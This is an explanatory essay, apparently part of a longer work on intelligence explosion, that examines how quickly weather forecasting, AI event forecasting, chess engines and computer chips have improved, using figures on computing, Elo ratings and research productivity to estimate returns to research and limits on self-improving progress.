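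### What machine learning changed

The machine-learning model *GraphCast* (2022) learned from a reconstruction of past weather how the atmosphere tends to change over six hours. It makes longer forecasts by feeding its own output back in, without solving the equations of physics. It produces a global ten-day forecast in under a minute, and it beat the most accurate conventional system of its kind on 90% of 1,380 measures. According to *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026), such models use orders of magnitude less computation than physics-based ones.

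The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began issuing machine-learned forecasts in 2025. According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, these forecasts have errors 5 to 15% lower than those of its physics model for most variables, at lead times of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, they match the physics model's accuracy up to a day further ahead, an improvement that used to take a decade.

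On the percentage curve that Thompson and colleagues fitted to five-day forecasts, the 5 to 15% improvement would have taken between 6 and 300 times as much computing, or 4 to 14 years of growth at NOAA's usual pace. This estimate is rough, since it applies a curve for American temperature forecasts to a European system and many other variables. Still, it suggests that a new method that takes less computing to run can cancel years of rising recalcitrance.

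But the machine-learned models were trained on about 40 years of weather data that a physics model helped to produce by filling the gaps between observations. ECMWF's machine-learned model also tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones, and Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite studies in which such models fail on extremes with no precedent in their training data. ECMWF says in its *Newsletter No 187* (2026) that it wants to combine the two approaches rather than replace physics-based modelling.

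Experts once thought that forecasting the weather from past data was hopeless. One estimate was that it would take 10³⁰ years of records. It assumed that a forecaster would look for a past day almost identical to today and copy what happened next, and such close matches are extremely rare. Neural networks instead learn general patterns, and can apply what they learn from storms in one region to storms in another. The estimate may have been reasonable for the old method, but it greatly overstated the difficulty of the problem.

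### Whether the two-week limit has moved

Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that machine-learned weather models lack the butterfly effect. Tiny errors in the starting state grew at a steady exponential rate, without the early burst that physics models produce. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) compared four other models, all probabilistic, with a physics-based system and found that the four also did not reproduce the burst well.

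To find out why, Hassanzadeh and colleagues used a simplified mathematical atmosphere with 8 slow variables for large weather systems and 256 fast ones for small disturbances. They trained 12 networks of the same design on different selections of the data. The networks trained on every variable at every time step reproduced something like the butterfly effect, but their errors in forecasting the slow variables were about seven times as large as those of networks trained only on the slow variables at wider intervals. A network trained without the fast variables learns their average effect on the slow ones and doesn't pick up the rapid errors they would introduce.

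Pangu-Weather, another machine-learned model, showed a similar pattern. It comes in versions that step forward 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours at a time. The 24-hour version stayed skilful for 9.3 days and the 1-hour version for only 2.0 days. But the 1-hour version also feeds its output back 24 times as often, which gives its errors more chances to build up and probably explains part of the difference.

Vonich and Hakim challenge the limit more directly. For 732 starting times in 2020, they repeatedly adjusted the starting state they gave GraphCast until its forecast matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. This cut the squared error at ten days by 86% on average. In 61 cases they matched the forecast to 32 days of weather, and these forecasts stayed useful by the usual standard for 27.5 days. They conclude that some starting states allow skilful forecasts far beyond two weeks. But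 nobody knows how to find such a state without already knowing what the weather will do.

It is also unclear whether the adjusted states are closer to the truth, since they might contain errors that cancel GraphCast's own. Vonich and Hakim tested this by giving the same states to Pangu-Weather. After four days, the adjustments had cut GraphCast's error by 62% and Pangu-Weather's by only 21%. Some of this gap arises because Pangu-Weather can't use all the information in the adjusted states, but the gap also suggests that much of the gain was specific to GraphCast.

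In a follow-up, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models*, Vonich and Hakim (2026) adjusted the model instead of the starting states. The forecasts improved by a similar amount, so a better match to the later weather cannot by itself show whether the starting state or the model was wrong. They then kept an adjustment to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both models, which narrowed the gap between the two models' gains from 64% to 10%. This looks like a promising way to separate the two kinds of error, but it still requires knowing the later weather.

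The disagreement is mainly about how strongly small disturbances affect large weather systems. If the effect is weak, as Vonich and Hakim suspect, models that leave out the butterfly effect lose little accuracy, but if it is strong, they make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. The limit for working forecasts has not moved. They have useful skill to a little over nine days, so a limit near 15 days leaves about six days to gain, which would take some 60 years at the old pace. A limit near 27 days would leave three times as much room for improvement.

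### Scoring forecasts of world events

Forecasters of elections, wars and prices have no equations like those for the weather, and many of the events they forecast happen only once. They usually give probabilities and judge them with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

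Even an ideal forecaster doesn't score zero. Suppose that, given everything anyone could know today, an event has a 70% chance. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.09 seven times in ten and 0.49 three times in ten, which averages 0.21. In general, if the best possible probability is *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

Only the second term measures the forecaster's mistakes. In the example, someone who says 60% has an expected score of 0.22, and someone who says 90% has an expected score of 0.25, which is no better than always saying 50%.

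### Machines catch up with expert forecasters

*ForecastBench* (Karger et al., 2024) is the leading test of AI forecasting. It uses only questions whose answers nobody knows when the forecast is made, so a model cannot have seen the answers in its training data. In the first results, the best language models did worse than superforecasters.

In February 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) found that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that models would pass them by mid-2027. By July, the Forecasting Research Institute had announced that AI had probably drawn level with skilled human forecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that "level" means statistically indistinguishable. The models had gone from clearly behind to about equal in less than two years.

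An AI then won the summer season of the Metaculus Cup, a contest with hundreds of entrants, on September 5th, 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, it was the first AI to win, and other AIs came second and fifth. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* also reports that AIs took the top two places.

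One season's tournament win can't settle whether AI forecasts better than the best people. The newsletter Telling the Future, whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests. With hundreds of entrants, the winner also needs some luck, though luck is a less likely explanation for three AIs in the top five than for one in first place.

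A forecasting system's average score may also overstate how useful it is to a government or an investor, because some test questions matter little to them. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) objects to questions about chess players' ratings in ForecastBench and about podcast rankings in a Metaculus series for AI.

It is hard to say how much effort this progress took. Hindustan Times credits much of it to the handful of companies that spend huge sums on larger language models, and those companies were not mainly trying to improve forecasting. Start-ups have also added their own methods. Some combine models from different companies and have them debate the answer, and Mantic, a British firm, gives its system paywalled data. Start-ups can also show a system only what people knew at some past date, ask it to forecast what followed, and repeat this with different instructions. A human forecaster who already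 knows the result cannot do this. These methods seem to give only a short lead, since Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

### How much error anyone could remove

Similar scores for people and machines do not show whether both are close to the best possible forecast or far from it, because most of a good forecaster's score can come from error that nobody can remove. In the example above, a forecaster who is wrong by ten percentage points on every question scores 0.22, while a perfect one scores 0.21.

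Detecting such a difference also takes many questions. ForecastBench's original comparison with people used 200, according to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025). If every event had a 70% chance and the questions were independent, luck would typically shift the gap between our two forecasters by about 0.0065 in either direction over 200 questions. The true gap is only 0.01, so the test would often fail to show that the perfect forecaster is better. Two forecasters can therefore be statistically indistinguishable even when one of them still has a lot to learn.

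Better information can remove more error than better judgment. Suppose a new source of data shows that, of the events given a 70% chance, half really have a 95% chance and half a 45% chance. The ideal score falls from 0.21 to about 0.15, while correcting a ten-point mistake on every question improves the score by only 0.01. This suggests that a forecaster who already judges well should look for new data, much as weather centres need wind measurements over the tropics. AI has an advantage in finding it because it can read so much. Telling the Future mentions that Preseen's system read Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one Metaculus question, and estimates that a model can do a week of a person's research in half an hour.

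According to the same newsletter, AI forecasters are not close to their ceiling, partly because some of their faults look easy to fix. For example, they cannot read some web pages. Like people, they are also sometimes overconfident or misapply the rules of probability. Nobody has a good estimate of the ceiling. Weather forecasters can estimate theirs by rerunning a simulated atmosphere with slightly different starting states and seeing how quickly the results diverge, but there is no comparable simulation of politics. Some of the uncertainty also comes from decisions that people have not yet made, and reading about the present cannot remove it completely.

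Forecasting probably has more room to improve on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if someone takes a certain action. Planners need answers to these questions. Astral Codex Ten reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on them about a year earlier, the systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions, and that experts still thought the systems worse than top superforecasters. Conditional questions are also harder to learn from, because forecasters can see only what followed the action someone took.

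## Chess: planning by search

A planner needs to know what would happen after each possible action, and in chess the rules determine this exactly. A chess program, or engine, plans by searching through its legal moves, then every reply to each one, and so on until it runs out of time. It then gives each position where the search stops a score, called an evaluation, and works backwards, assuming that each player always picks the move that is best for them. Chess programmers call one move by one player a ply, so a search ten plies deep covers five moves by each side.

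### The cost of looking one move further

According to the Chess Programming Wiki, a position has about 35 to 38 legal moves on average. If an engine examined all of them, each extra ply would multiply the work by at least 35, so searching a billion positions would let it look less than six plies ahead.

Engines search much deeper by ignoring most moves. The Stockfish project, which develops the leading engine, describes three methods in its FAQ. Pruning drops moves that look bad, reductions search doubtful moves less deeply, and extensions search important moves, such as checks, more deeply. The computation needed to look ahead then depends on the effective branching factor, the average number by which each extra ply multiplies the work.

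| Plies ahead | Positions to examine, factor of 2 | Positions to examine, factor of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 20 | 1 million | 3,300 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 11 million |

With a budget of a million positions, the first engine searches 20 plies ahead and the second searches 34. Better pruning makes faster hardware more useful, since doubling the speed adds one ply for the first engine and 1.7 for the second. But the number of positions to search still grows exponentially with depth.

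Small differences in the branching factor matter a lot in deep searches. In *Useful data*, a collection of measurements from the Stockfish project, version 10 of the engine examines about 121 billion positions to reach a depth of 49 plies from the starting position, and version 17 examines 357 million, a reduction by a factor of 338. The branching factors are 1.68 and 1.49. Not all of this reduction is a gain, because the newer version skips more moves, and a search that discards more than 90% of moves misses some short checkmates that a full search would find.

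### Fifty points a year

Chess players measure skill with the Elo rating. A player rated 100 points above an opponent should score 64% against them, counting a draw as half a win. Each 400-point increase in the rating gap multiplies the odds by ten.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, used the history of these ratings to argue against an intelligence explosion in a 2018 series for CITP, the university's centre for technology policy. The ratings of the best programs had risen in a nearly straight line for more than 30 years, by about 50 points a year, while computing power and the efficiency of the algorithms both grew exponentially. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* also finds a linear trend. The largest jump in its data, in 2008, equalled four years of ordinary progress and came partly from new hardware in the contest.

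Felten asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, so that exponential growth in a machine's intelligence brought only linear growth in its skill as a designer. Leaving out a constant, he writes this as

dI/dt = log I

Intelligence then grows as T log T, where T is time, which is only slightly faster than linear growth. In Bostrom's terms, effort rises in proportion to *I*, and recalcitrance rises almost as fast, as *I*/log *I*. Felten thinks it very plausible that machine design has such diminishing returns, though he says nobody can know for sure.

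Felten's equation assumes that design skill determines how many *units* of intelligence a machine adds each year. If design skill instead determines the *percentage* by which intelligence grows each year, the equation becomes dI/dt = *I* log *I*, which falls in Ord's narrow band between exponential growth and blow-up. Suppose two systems start at an intelligence of 10 and both improve by 23% a year at first. Under Felten's equation, a system reaches 100 after 24 years and 1,000 after 171. Under the other equation, it reaches those levels after 7 and 11 years. The chess record does not show which equation is right for machine design, because playing better chess does not make a program better at designing chess programs.

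### Old engines on new machines

Chess engines' ratings have risen through both better hardware and better software. To separate the two effects, hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, ran Rebel 6, a strong engine of the mid-1990s, on a modern processor against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it about 941 points below Stockfish's rating of 3630 under those conditions, at about 2689. Rebel had been rated 2415 on a Pentium 90, a typical processor of its time, so about 200 times as much computing added 274 points. The old engine on the old machine was 1,215 points behind the new engine on the new one, so hardware accounts for 23% of the gap and software for 77%.

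The two published ratings come from different lists, which are hard to compare. If one list ran 100 points higher than the other, software's share would be between 72% and 84%.

We can also compare the two contributions without ratings, using hippke's other results. Rebel had to examine about 16 million positions per move to play as well as Stockfish 13 did with 20,000, a factor of 800. That is 9.6 doublings from software, against 7.6 from hardware, so software's share falls to 56%. The split was similar between 2013 and 2021. Good desktop processors became about 8 times as fast (three doublings), and Stockfish 3 needed about 32 times as much computing to match Stockfish 13 (five doublings).

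Better software could also have beaten the world champion sooner. IBM's Deep Blue needed 480 special-purpose chess chips to defeat Garry Kasparov in 1997. *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) estimates that Stockfish 8, released in 2016, would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop processor.

In chess, more hardware is a poor substitute for good software. *The future of computer chess* (syzygy, 2025), on a computer-chess forum, discusses a match in which a strong engine from 2005 had 1,000 times as much time as Stockfish's 2020 version, on the same hardware, and still lost heavily. A project that could only buy more computers would have found it much harder to improve at chess than one that could also rewrite its engine.

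### Engines that taught themselves

In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules. A neural network suggested moves and evaluated positions, and a search used both to find better moves than the network could alone. The network then learned from these games, which improved the next round of searching. This loop let the system improve itself, but only at one game.

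According to *Stockfish (chess)*, AlphaZero trained for nine hours and reached Stockfish's level after four. Felten, in a follow-up to his post *Singularity Skepticism 3* (Princeton CITP, 2018), guessed that AlphaZero was rated about 3500 and Stockfish about 3400. On those rough figures, the first four hours took AlphaZero from random play to about 3400, and the next five added about 100 points. One reader objected that Stockfish had played without its opening library and with a fixed minute for each move, and Felten agreed that a full evaluation of AlphaZero needed more experiments.

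Stockfish also adopted a neural network in August 2020, one small enough to run quickly on an ordinary processor, so the engine could still search millions of positions. Version 14 learned from billions of positions supplied by Leela Chess Zero, another neural engine, and version 16 dropped the hand-written evaluation, according to the Chess Programming Wiki.

The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates versions of Stockfish on a single model of processor, so any gains come from software. The table shows how quickly the ratings rose in fast games (8 seconds per player) and slow ones (2 minutes and 24 seconds), both with a little extra time for each move.

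| Period | Versions | Points per year, fast games | Points per year, slow games |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2016 to January 2020 | 8 to 11 | 39 | 41 |
| January 2020 to October 2021 | 11 to 14.1 | 163 | 93 |
| October 2021 to January 2026 | 14.1 to 18 | 25 | 14 |

Neural networks sped up progress for a while, but it then became slower than it had been before them. In 2018 Felten predicted that ratings would level off within a few years, because the best engines were close to perfect play. He was too early, since Stockfish gained 268 points in slow games between February 2018 and January 2026. But the recent slowdown looks like the one he expected, and it is sharper in slow games, where engines play best.

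Figures from Stockfish's developers suggest faster progress than the Computer Chess Index does. They report that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, and that version 19 gained up to 44 more. On the index, version 18 gained only 10 to 31 points over version 17. Much of this difference probably comes from how the testers handle draws.

### Smaller gains and more draws

The results in *Useful data* also show how much an engine gains from more thinking time. Each row of the table gives the average gain per doubling over three doublings, which together gave the engine eight times its usual time. For Stockfish 14, the gain is how much the extra time reduced Stockfish 17's lead over it.

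| Engine | Starting time per player | Points gained per doubling | Odds of winning multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Stockfish | 10 seconds | 131 | 2.1 |
| Older Stockfish | 60 seconds | 73 | 1.5 |
| Stockfish 14 | 10 seconds | 61 | 1.4 |
| Stockfish 14 | 60 seconds | 39 | 1.25 |

Both engines gained less per doubling when they started with more time. The stronger engine also gained less than the older one at the same starting time, although different opening positions make that comparison less reliable.

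Draws are part of the reason. If neither player makes a serious mistake from a balanced opening, the game is drawn, even if one player is stronger. The Stockfish FAQ says that top engines draw nearly 100% of games from balanced openings against engines of similar strength. It gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws, a convincing victory that amounts to only about 60 Elo points. With the same ratio of wins to losses and no draws, the difference would be about 390 points.

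Testers therefore start many games from positions that already favour one side, and have each engine play both sides. In 60-second games on the same machines, Stockfish 17 was 164 points ahead of Stockfish 14 on one set of such openings and only 72 points ahead on a more balanced set. The engines tied 62% of the game pairs on the balanced set and 15% on the other.

Endgames also suggest that engines are approaching perfect play. Databases hold the correct result of every position with up to seven pieces. The six-piece database added about 16 points to Stockfish's rating in versions 7 to 11 but less than 3 points in version 15, presumably because the newer engine finds most of those answers without help. This is weaker evidence about crowded positions, where nobody knows the correct result.

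### Linear on one scale, exponential on another

Some of Felten's readers objected that a straight line in Elo is exponential improvement. As Ord explains in the Forethought paper, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of playing strength, on which the odds of one player beating another are the ratio of their strengths. A player with twice the strength has two-to-one odds of winning. Gaining 50 Elo points a year therefore means strength grows 33% a year and doubles every 2.4 years. Both scales predict the same results, so we can't tell from the games which scale is right.

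Felten accepted that the two scales are equivalent but argued that Elo is the natural one for chess. Arpad Elo proposed it long before the debate about AI, and the US Chess Federation divides players into classes 200 points wide. This is a good reason to use Elo in chess tournaments, but it does not show that an engine's next 200 points add as much intelligence as its last 200, which Felten needs for his conclusion about machines that design machines. One reader answered that we can only rank players, and that any number attached to the ranking is arbitrary. Felten replied that this was arguably correct for chess, but that many other tasks have a natural measure, such as the error rate in recognizing images.

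Whether returns diminish also depends on the scale. On the Elo scale, an engine that gains a fixed number of points per doubling of computing always has diminishing returns, because each point takes a fixed percentage more computing than the last. On the strength scale, returns diminish only if doubling the computing less than doubles the odds, which is a gain of less than about 120 points. The older Stockfish gained 131 points per doubling in 10-second games, so its returns on this scale were increasing slightly, while those in the other three rows of the table were diminishing.

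Even a ceiling on chess ratings can depend on the rating scale. Felten calculates how close a nearly perfect player comes to a perfect one. If a player makes one mistake every 100 moves and a game lasts 50 moves, half of its games contain no mistakes. It draws those games and at worst loses the rest, so it scores at least 25% and is less than 200 rating points behind. The table extends his calculation to better players.

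| Moves per mistake | Share of games with a mistake | Largest possible gap to perfect play, Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 191 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 17 |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 2 |

Each row is a tenfold improvement in accuracy, yet the first step can close at most 174 of the 191 points and the next only about 16. The rating has an upper limit, but the number of moves per mistake does not. Ord makes the same point about machines, whose average time between failures can grow without limit while their reliability can't exceed 100%. AI agents' time horizons are a similar kind of measure.

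On any scale, we can say which of two engines is better, when engines passed the human champion, and how much computing an old engine needs to match a new one, since matching requires only that the two be equally strong. As the first section explained, taking logarithms also leaves the date of a blow-up unchanged, though Ord adds that this holds only if neither measure has a ceiling that the other lacks. But whether progress is linear or exponential, whether it is speeding up, and what share of it comes from software all depend on the scale.

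Comparing engines by the computing they need avoids the problem of scale, but it can mislead because a large saving in computing can go with a small gain in play. Stockfish 14 needed about 6 times as long as version 17 to play equally well in games of 10 seconds, and about 16 times as long in games of 60 seconds. (The second figure is an extrapolation, since the largest handicap tested was 8 times.) The two versions came out a little over three years apart, so by this measure the software's efficiency doubled every 10 to 15 months. Over the same period the engine gained only 75 points in slow games on the Computer Chess Index. The factor is larger in longer games partly because extra time helps so little there that an old engine needs a great deal of it to make up a small difference.

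### What real planning lacks

One of Felten's readers suggested that running a company or an economy is essentially a game like chess. Another replied that chess is unusually easy for a machine because nothing happens by chance, both players see the whole board, the moves are limited and it is clear who has won.

A chess engine's most important advantage is a perfect simulator. It can compute the board 40 plies ahead as accurately as the board after the next move, provided the players make the predicted moves. Weather forecasters and people planning a business or a war have to use models that make mistakes. As with the 20-step plan in the section on prediction, their chance of getting every step right shrinks as the plan gets longer. Better pruning lets a planner search further ahead but doesn't correct the model, so beyond some depth the planner gains more from better predictions than from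 more search.

AlphaZero's learning also depends on the simulator. It could play as many games as its computers allowed and know each result for certain. A planner could not improve in the same way if its actions took months to show results and it could not reset the world to try again. The recalcitrance of its planning would depend mostly on how quickly it could get new evidence.

Chess also gives both sides equal armies, which is why so many games between strong engines end in draws. Real rivals rarely start with equal resources. One reader of hippke's post asked for matches in which the stronger engine starts with fewer pieces, to measure how much missing material better play can make up for. That measurement would be more useful than the ratings for comparing two projects with unequal resources.

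## Computer chips: steady progress from ever more researchers

Weather forecasts and chess engines improved partly because they ran on faster chips, which forecasters and chess programmers did not have to invent. Chipmakers did that research, and economists have estimated how much it took. Progress in chips is also easier to measure than progress in chess. Chips calculate with tiny electrical switches called transistors, and people can count them and agree that one chip has twice as many as another.

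In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he changed this to every two years, and the industry kept up roughly that pace, known as Moore's law, for four decades. Recalcitrance depends on effort as well as progress, and the effort was rising too, so the steady pace doesn't show that chips stayed equally easy to improve.

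### Eighteen times as many researchers

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as a technology's growth rate divided by the number of researchers working on it. If raising chip density by 35% a year once took 1,000 researchers and now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. Research productivity is the inverse of percentage recalcitrance.

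"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and development by the income of a highly educated worker. A firm that spends $15 million when such a worker earns $100,000 therefore has 150 "effective" researchers, even if a third of the money went on equipment. For chips, the paper adds up the spending of Intel and more than two dozen other chipmakers and equipment suppliers.

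Between 1971 and 2014, the density of transistors on chips grew by about 35% a year, doubling every two years. (Growth rates in this section are continuously compounded.) Over the same period, research effort rose 18-fold, or about 7% a year. Because density kept growing at the same rate while effort rose, research productivity fell by about 7% a year, halving every ten years.

Bloom and colleagues found the same pattern in farming and medicine. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for corn, soybean, cotton and wheat yields. They found a similar decline for cancer and heart disease when they compared the years of life gained from falling death rates with the number of clinical trials or scientific papers. Among American firms, research productivity fell by around 8 to 10% a year. According to the blog Nintil, Böeing and Hünermund later applied the method to firms in Germany and China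 and got the same result.

Nintil also argues that the question in the paper's title is too general to be useful. At least for chips, the answer depends on the unit used to measure progress.

### Harder per doubling, easier per transistor

Doubling every two years for 43 years makes 21.5 doublings, or a roughly 3-million-fold increase in density. By the end, 18 times as many researchers were adding about 3 million times as many transistors every two years. Percentage recalcitrance, the research needed for each doubling, therefore rose 18-fold, while absolute recalcitrance, the research needed for each added transistor, fell to about 1/165,000 of its starting level.

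Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* post on an early version of the paper makes a similar objection. It counts 25 doublings since the early 1970s and argues that no one should be surprised if going from 32 million times the original density to 64 million takes more researchers than the first doubling did. Exponential growth is easy to write down, but that is no reason to expect it from a fixed number of researchers. This is a fair point about the word "harder", but Bloom and colleagues were asking how much research it takes to keep an economy growing at a constant percentage, and percentage growth is the right unit for that question.

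To find out whether chips could have driven their own improvement, we need the return to research, *r*. For chips, this is the 35% growth in density divided by the 6.7% growth in research effort, or about 5.2. Each doubling took only about 14% more research effort than the one before.

| Technology | Growth a year | Fall in research productivity a year | Return to research, r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density, 1971 to 2014 | 35% | 7% | About 5 |
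| Crop yields | Under 2% | About 5% | Under 0.4 |
| The whole US economy since the 1930s | Under 2% | About 5% | About 0.3 |

Research productivity fell faster for chips than for crops, yet the return to research was more than ten times as high for chips. We therefore can't infer much about an intelligence explosion from how fast research productivity falls unless we compare that with how fast the technology improves.

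Cunningham and colleagues cite the same paper for what looks like the opposite conclusion, that chips have never come near self-sustaining acceleration. With a fixed number of researchers, progress accelerates if a 1% higher level of technology speeds up further progress by more than 1%. They report that the effect is well below 1% in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. With an *r* of 5 it would be about 0.8% for chips, assuming that researchers do not get in one another's way. But a 1% improvement in chips does not lead to 1% more engineers. If it did, that would add another 1%, for a total of 1.8%, and progress would accelerate.

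### Yudkowsky's argument from Moore's law

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes asking the futurist Ray Kurzweil about a graph of Moore's law. The line continued at the same slope past the date when a $1,000 computer would match a human brain, to the date when it would match a billion human brains. Yudkowsky asked why the arrival of minds with a billion times as much computing power wouldn't change the trend. Kurzweil replied that those minds would be what kept it going.

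Yudkowsky thinks this gets the causes backwards. He argues that transistor counts double because engineers have done a certain amount of work, not because 18 months have passed, so faster engineers should produce a faster Moore's law. He offers a deliberately naive calculation. Suppose human researchers double the speed of computers in 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on those computers, each doubling would take half as long as the last, as in Ord's version of Solomonoff's example, and the speed would become infinite after 36 months. He does not believe the figure, but thinks it points in the right direction.

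The calculation assumes that a fixed staff produced the historical doublings, but the staff was growing. Bloom and colleagues' spending data allow us to correct for this. If each doubling takes 14% more work than the last, the series ends after 42 months instead of 36. Yudkowsky complained that the difficulty of improving chips is hard to observe directly, since our main data are about how fast engineers improved them. The spending data are at least a rough measure of that difficulty, and they barely change his result.

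They are also evidence against Kurzweil's suggestion, as Yudkowsky understood it, that chips might get harder to improve at the same rate as the researchers got better. That would require each doubling to take twice as much work as the last, but for four decades it took 1.14 times as much. Yudkowsky says that a sudden change to that rate, just as machines took over the research, would be "a specific unsupported miraculous irregularity of the curve". He also quotes the researcher Carl Shulman, who observed that Intel does not employ 343 million people, presumably about the number it would need if research had grown in step with its chips.

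An *r* of 5 could even be too low for the case Yudkowsky describes. Economists estimate *r* from an industry that added more researchers, whereas he imagines researchers who think faster, and he expects speed to help more than numbers. If doubling the number of researchers raises their output by only 41%, as in the first section's example, because they duplicate some of each other's work, then each doubling in the record had the effect of only half a doubling in speed. The same record would then imply an *r* of about 10 for researchers who thought faster.

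### How much the count of researchers could be wrong

The figure of 18 is uncertain. In a January 2017 draft of the paper, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) estimated that the number of researchers had grown 75-fold and that research productivity fell by about 10% a year. The 75-fold increase is about four times the later figure, but *r* changes much less because growth rates depend on the logarithm of the increase.

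| Increase in research effort, 1971 to 2014 | Growth a year | Return to research, r |
|---|---|---|
| 18-fold (2020 article) | 6.7% | 5.2 |
| 75-fold (2017 draft) | 10% | 3.5 |
| About 1,700-fold | 17% | 2 |
| About 3-million-fold | 35% | 1 |

For *r* to be as low as 1, the industry's research effort would have to have grown 3-million-fold. No plausible way of counting engineers gives a figure close to that.

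A better objection is that the count of researchers leaves out the computers they used. Engineers have long designed chips on computers, and Yudkowsky notes that by 2013 the largest chips had over two billion transistors and nobody could have designed them by hand. Bloom and colleagues divide all spending by wages, so a dollar spent on a computer in 2014 counts for no more than a dollar spent on a far weaker one in 1971. Suppose computing contributed a fifth of the research and its power per dollar grew 35% a year. Then effective effort grew by nearly 14% a year instead of 7%, and *r* falls to about 2.5. Some of the progress that looks like the work of human engineers already came from using better chips to design new ones.

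Research in other industries probably matters less. Chipmakers borrowed from optics, chemistry and physics, and the count includes only part of that work. But research across the whole US economy grew by only about 4% a year, more slowly than chip research. If outside research grew at that rate, including it would slow the growth of total effort and raise *r*.

The count may also include too much, because chipmakers spent some of the money on things other than density, such as reducing power use or designing new products. If that share grew over time, the effort behind density alone rose less than 18-fold, and *r* would be higher still.

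The most serious problem is that density may be the wrong thing to measure. Until about 2004, smaller transistors were also faster, so a denser chip ran every program more quickly. Then, as Yudkowsky mentions, the trend in single-processor speed broke down while the trend in density continued. Chipmakers used the extra transistors to put several processors on each chip, which helps only with work that can run in parallel. For a digital researcher, the relevant measure is how much computing a dollar buys, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses that measure when it explains *r* for hardware. An *r* of 5 for density is therefore only a rough guide to the *r* that is relevant to self-improvement.

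### Since 2014

Bloom and colleagues' data end at about the time Moore's law began to slow. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said the doubling time had stretched from two years to about two and a half. The company's next manufacturing process, planned for 2016, did not reach volume production until 2019. The density of AI chips has recently grown by roughly 22% a year, a doubling about every three years. *r* has fallen to a little over 3 if research effort is still growing at its old rate of 7% a year, or to nearer 2 if effort is now growing at 10%.

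Factory costs have risen even faster than research costs. An old industry rule of thumb, named after the investor Arthur Rock, is that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. A leading plant now costs around $20 billion. If density doubles every two years and factory costs every four, each doubling of the factory budget buys two doublings of density, or fewer now that density is growing more slowly. More intelligence could lower the cost of a factory but would not remove the need for one.

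Chip designers have partly made up for slower scaling by specialising. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2023 that a single Nvidia processor had become about 1,000 times as fast at running AI models in a decade, and he divided the gain into four parts:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Simpler number formats | 16 |
| Instructions designed for AI | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing | 2.5 |
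| Skipping calculations that involve zeros | 2 |

These are a vendor's figures for its own products, but it is striking that manufacturing accounts for only the second-smallest factor. Some of the other gains can't happen twice. A designer who has gone from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers can halve their length only twice more, to a single bit. Dally's table looks like a burst of easy improvements that became available once someone wanted chips for a narrow purpose, and there is no strong reason to expect that pace to continue.

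Designers are still finding new ideas, however. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes how Nvidia now splits the work between two sets of processors, one for the memory-heavy phase and one for the calculation-heavy phase. This keeps more of the hardware busy at any moment without changing its peak speed, so anyone who tracks only peak speed will miss the gain. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, and companies such as Groq and Cerebras build around a faster kind of memory.

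### Why a loop through chips is slow

A high *r* means that progress accelerates if chips do the research. How fast it accelerates depends on how long a better chip takes to affect the next one. Engineers take years to design the chip. A factory then takes about three months to put each wafer of silicon through more than a thousand steps. A new manufacturing process may also need a new factory, which takes several years to build. The chips can run AI researchers only after they are made, and the project needs a great many new chips before they make up much of its computing power.

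Yudkowsky's paper illustrates this difference well, although he uses the example only to explain self-sustaining growth. In the first nuclear reactor, in 1942, each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, so the reaction grew. About 0.6% of the new neutrons came late, from the decay of fission fragments, and without them the average would have been below 1. The reaction therefore had to wait for them and took two minutes to double. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had alone given 1.0006, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. Yudkowsky describes an AI that explodes as one that can reinvest its gains "without the need to build new chip factories first". An AI that relied on better chips would have to wait for them, as the reaction waited for the late neutrons, whereas better software would take effect quickly, like the prompt neutrons.

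The table shows the effect on chips, assuming that each generation doubles computing power and at first takes two years, that *r* is 5, and that digital researchers speed up all the work except a fixed part of each generation, such as manufacturing.

| Part of each two-year generation that nobody can speed up | Time for ten doublings, years |
|---|---|
| None | 4.7 |
| Six months | 8.5 |
| One year | 12.3 |
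| Eighteen months | 16.2 |
| All of it | 20 |

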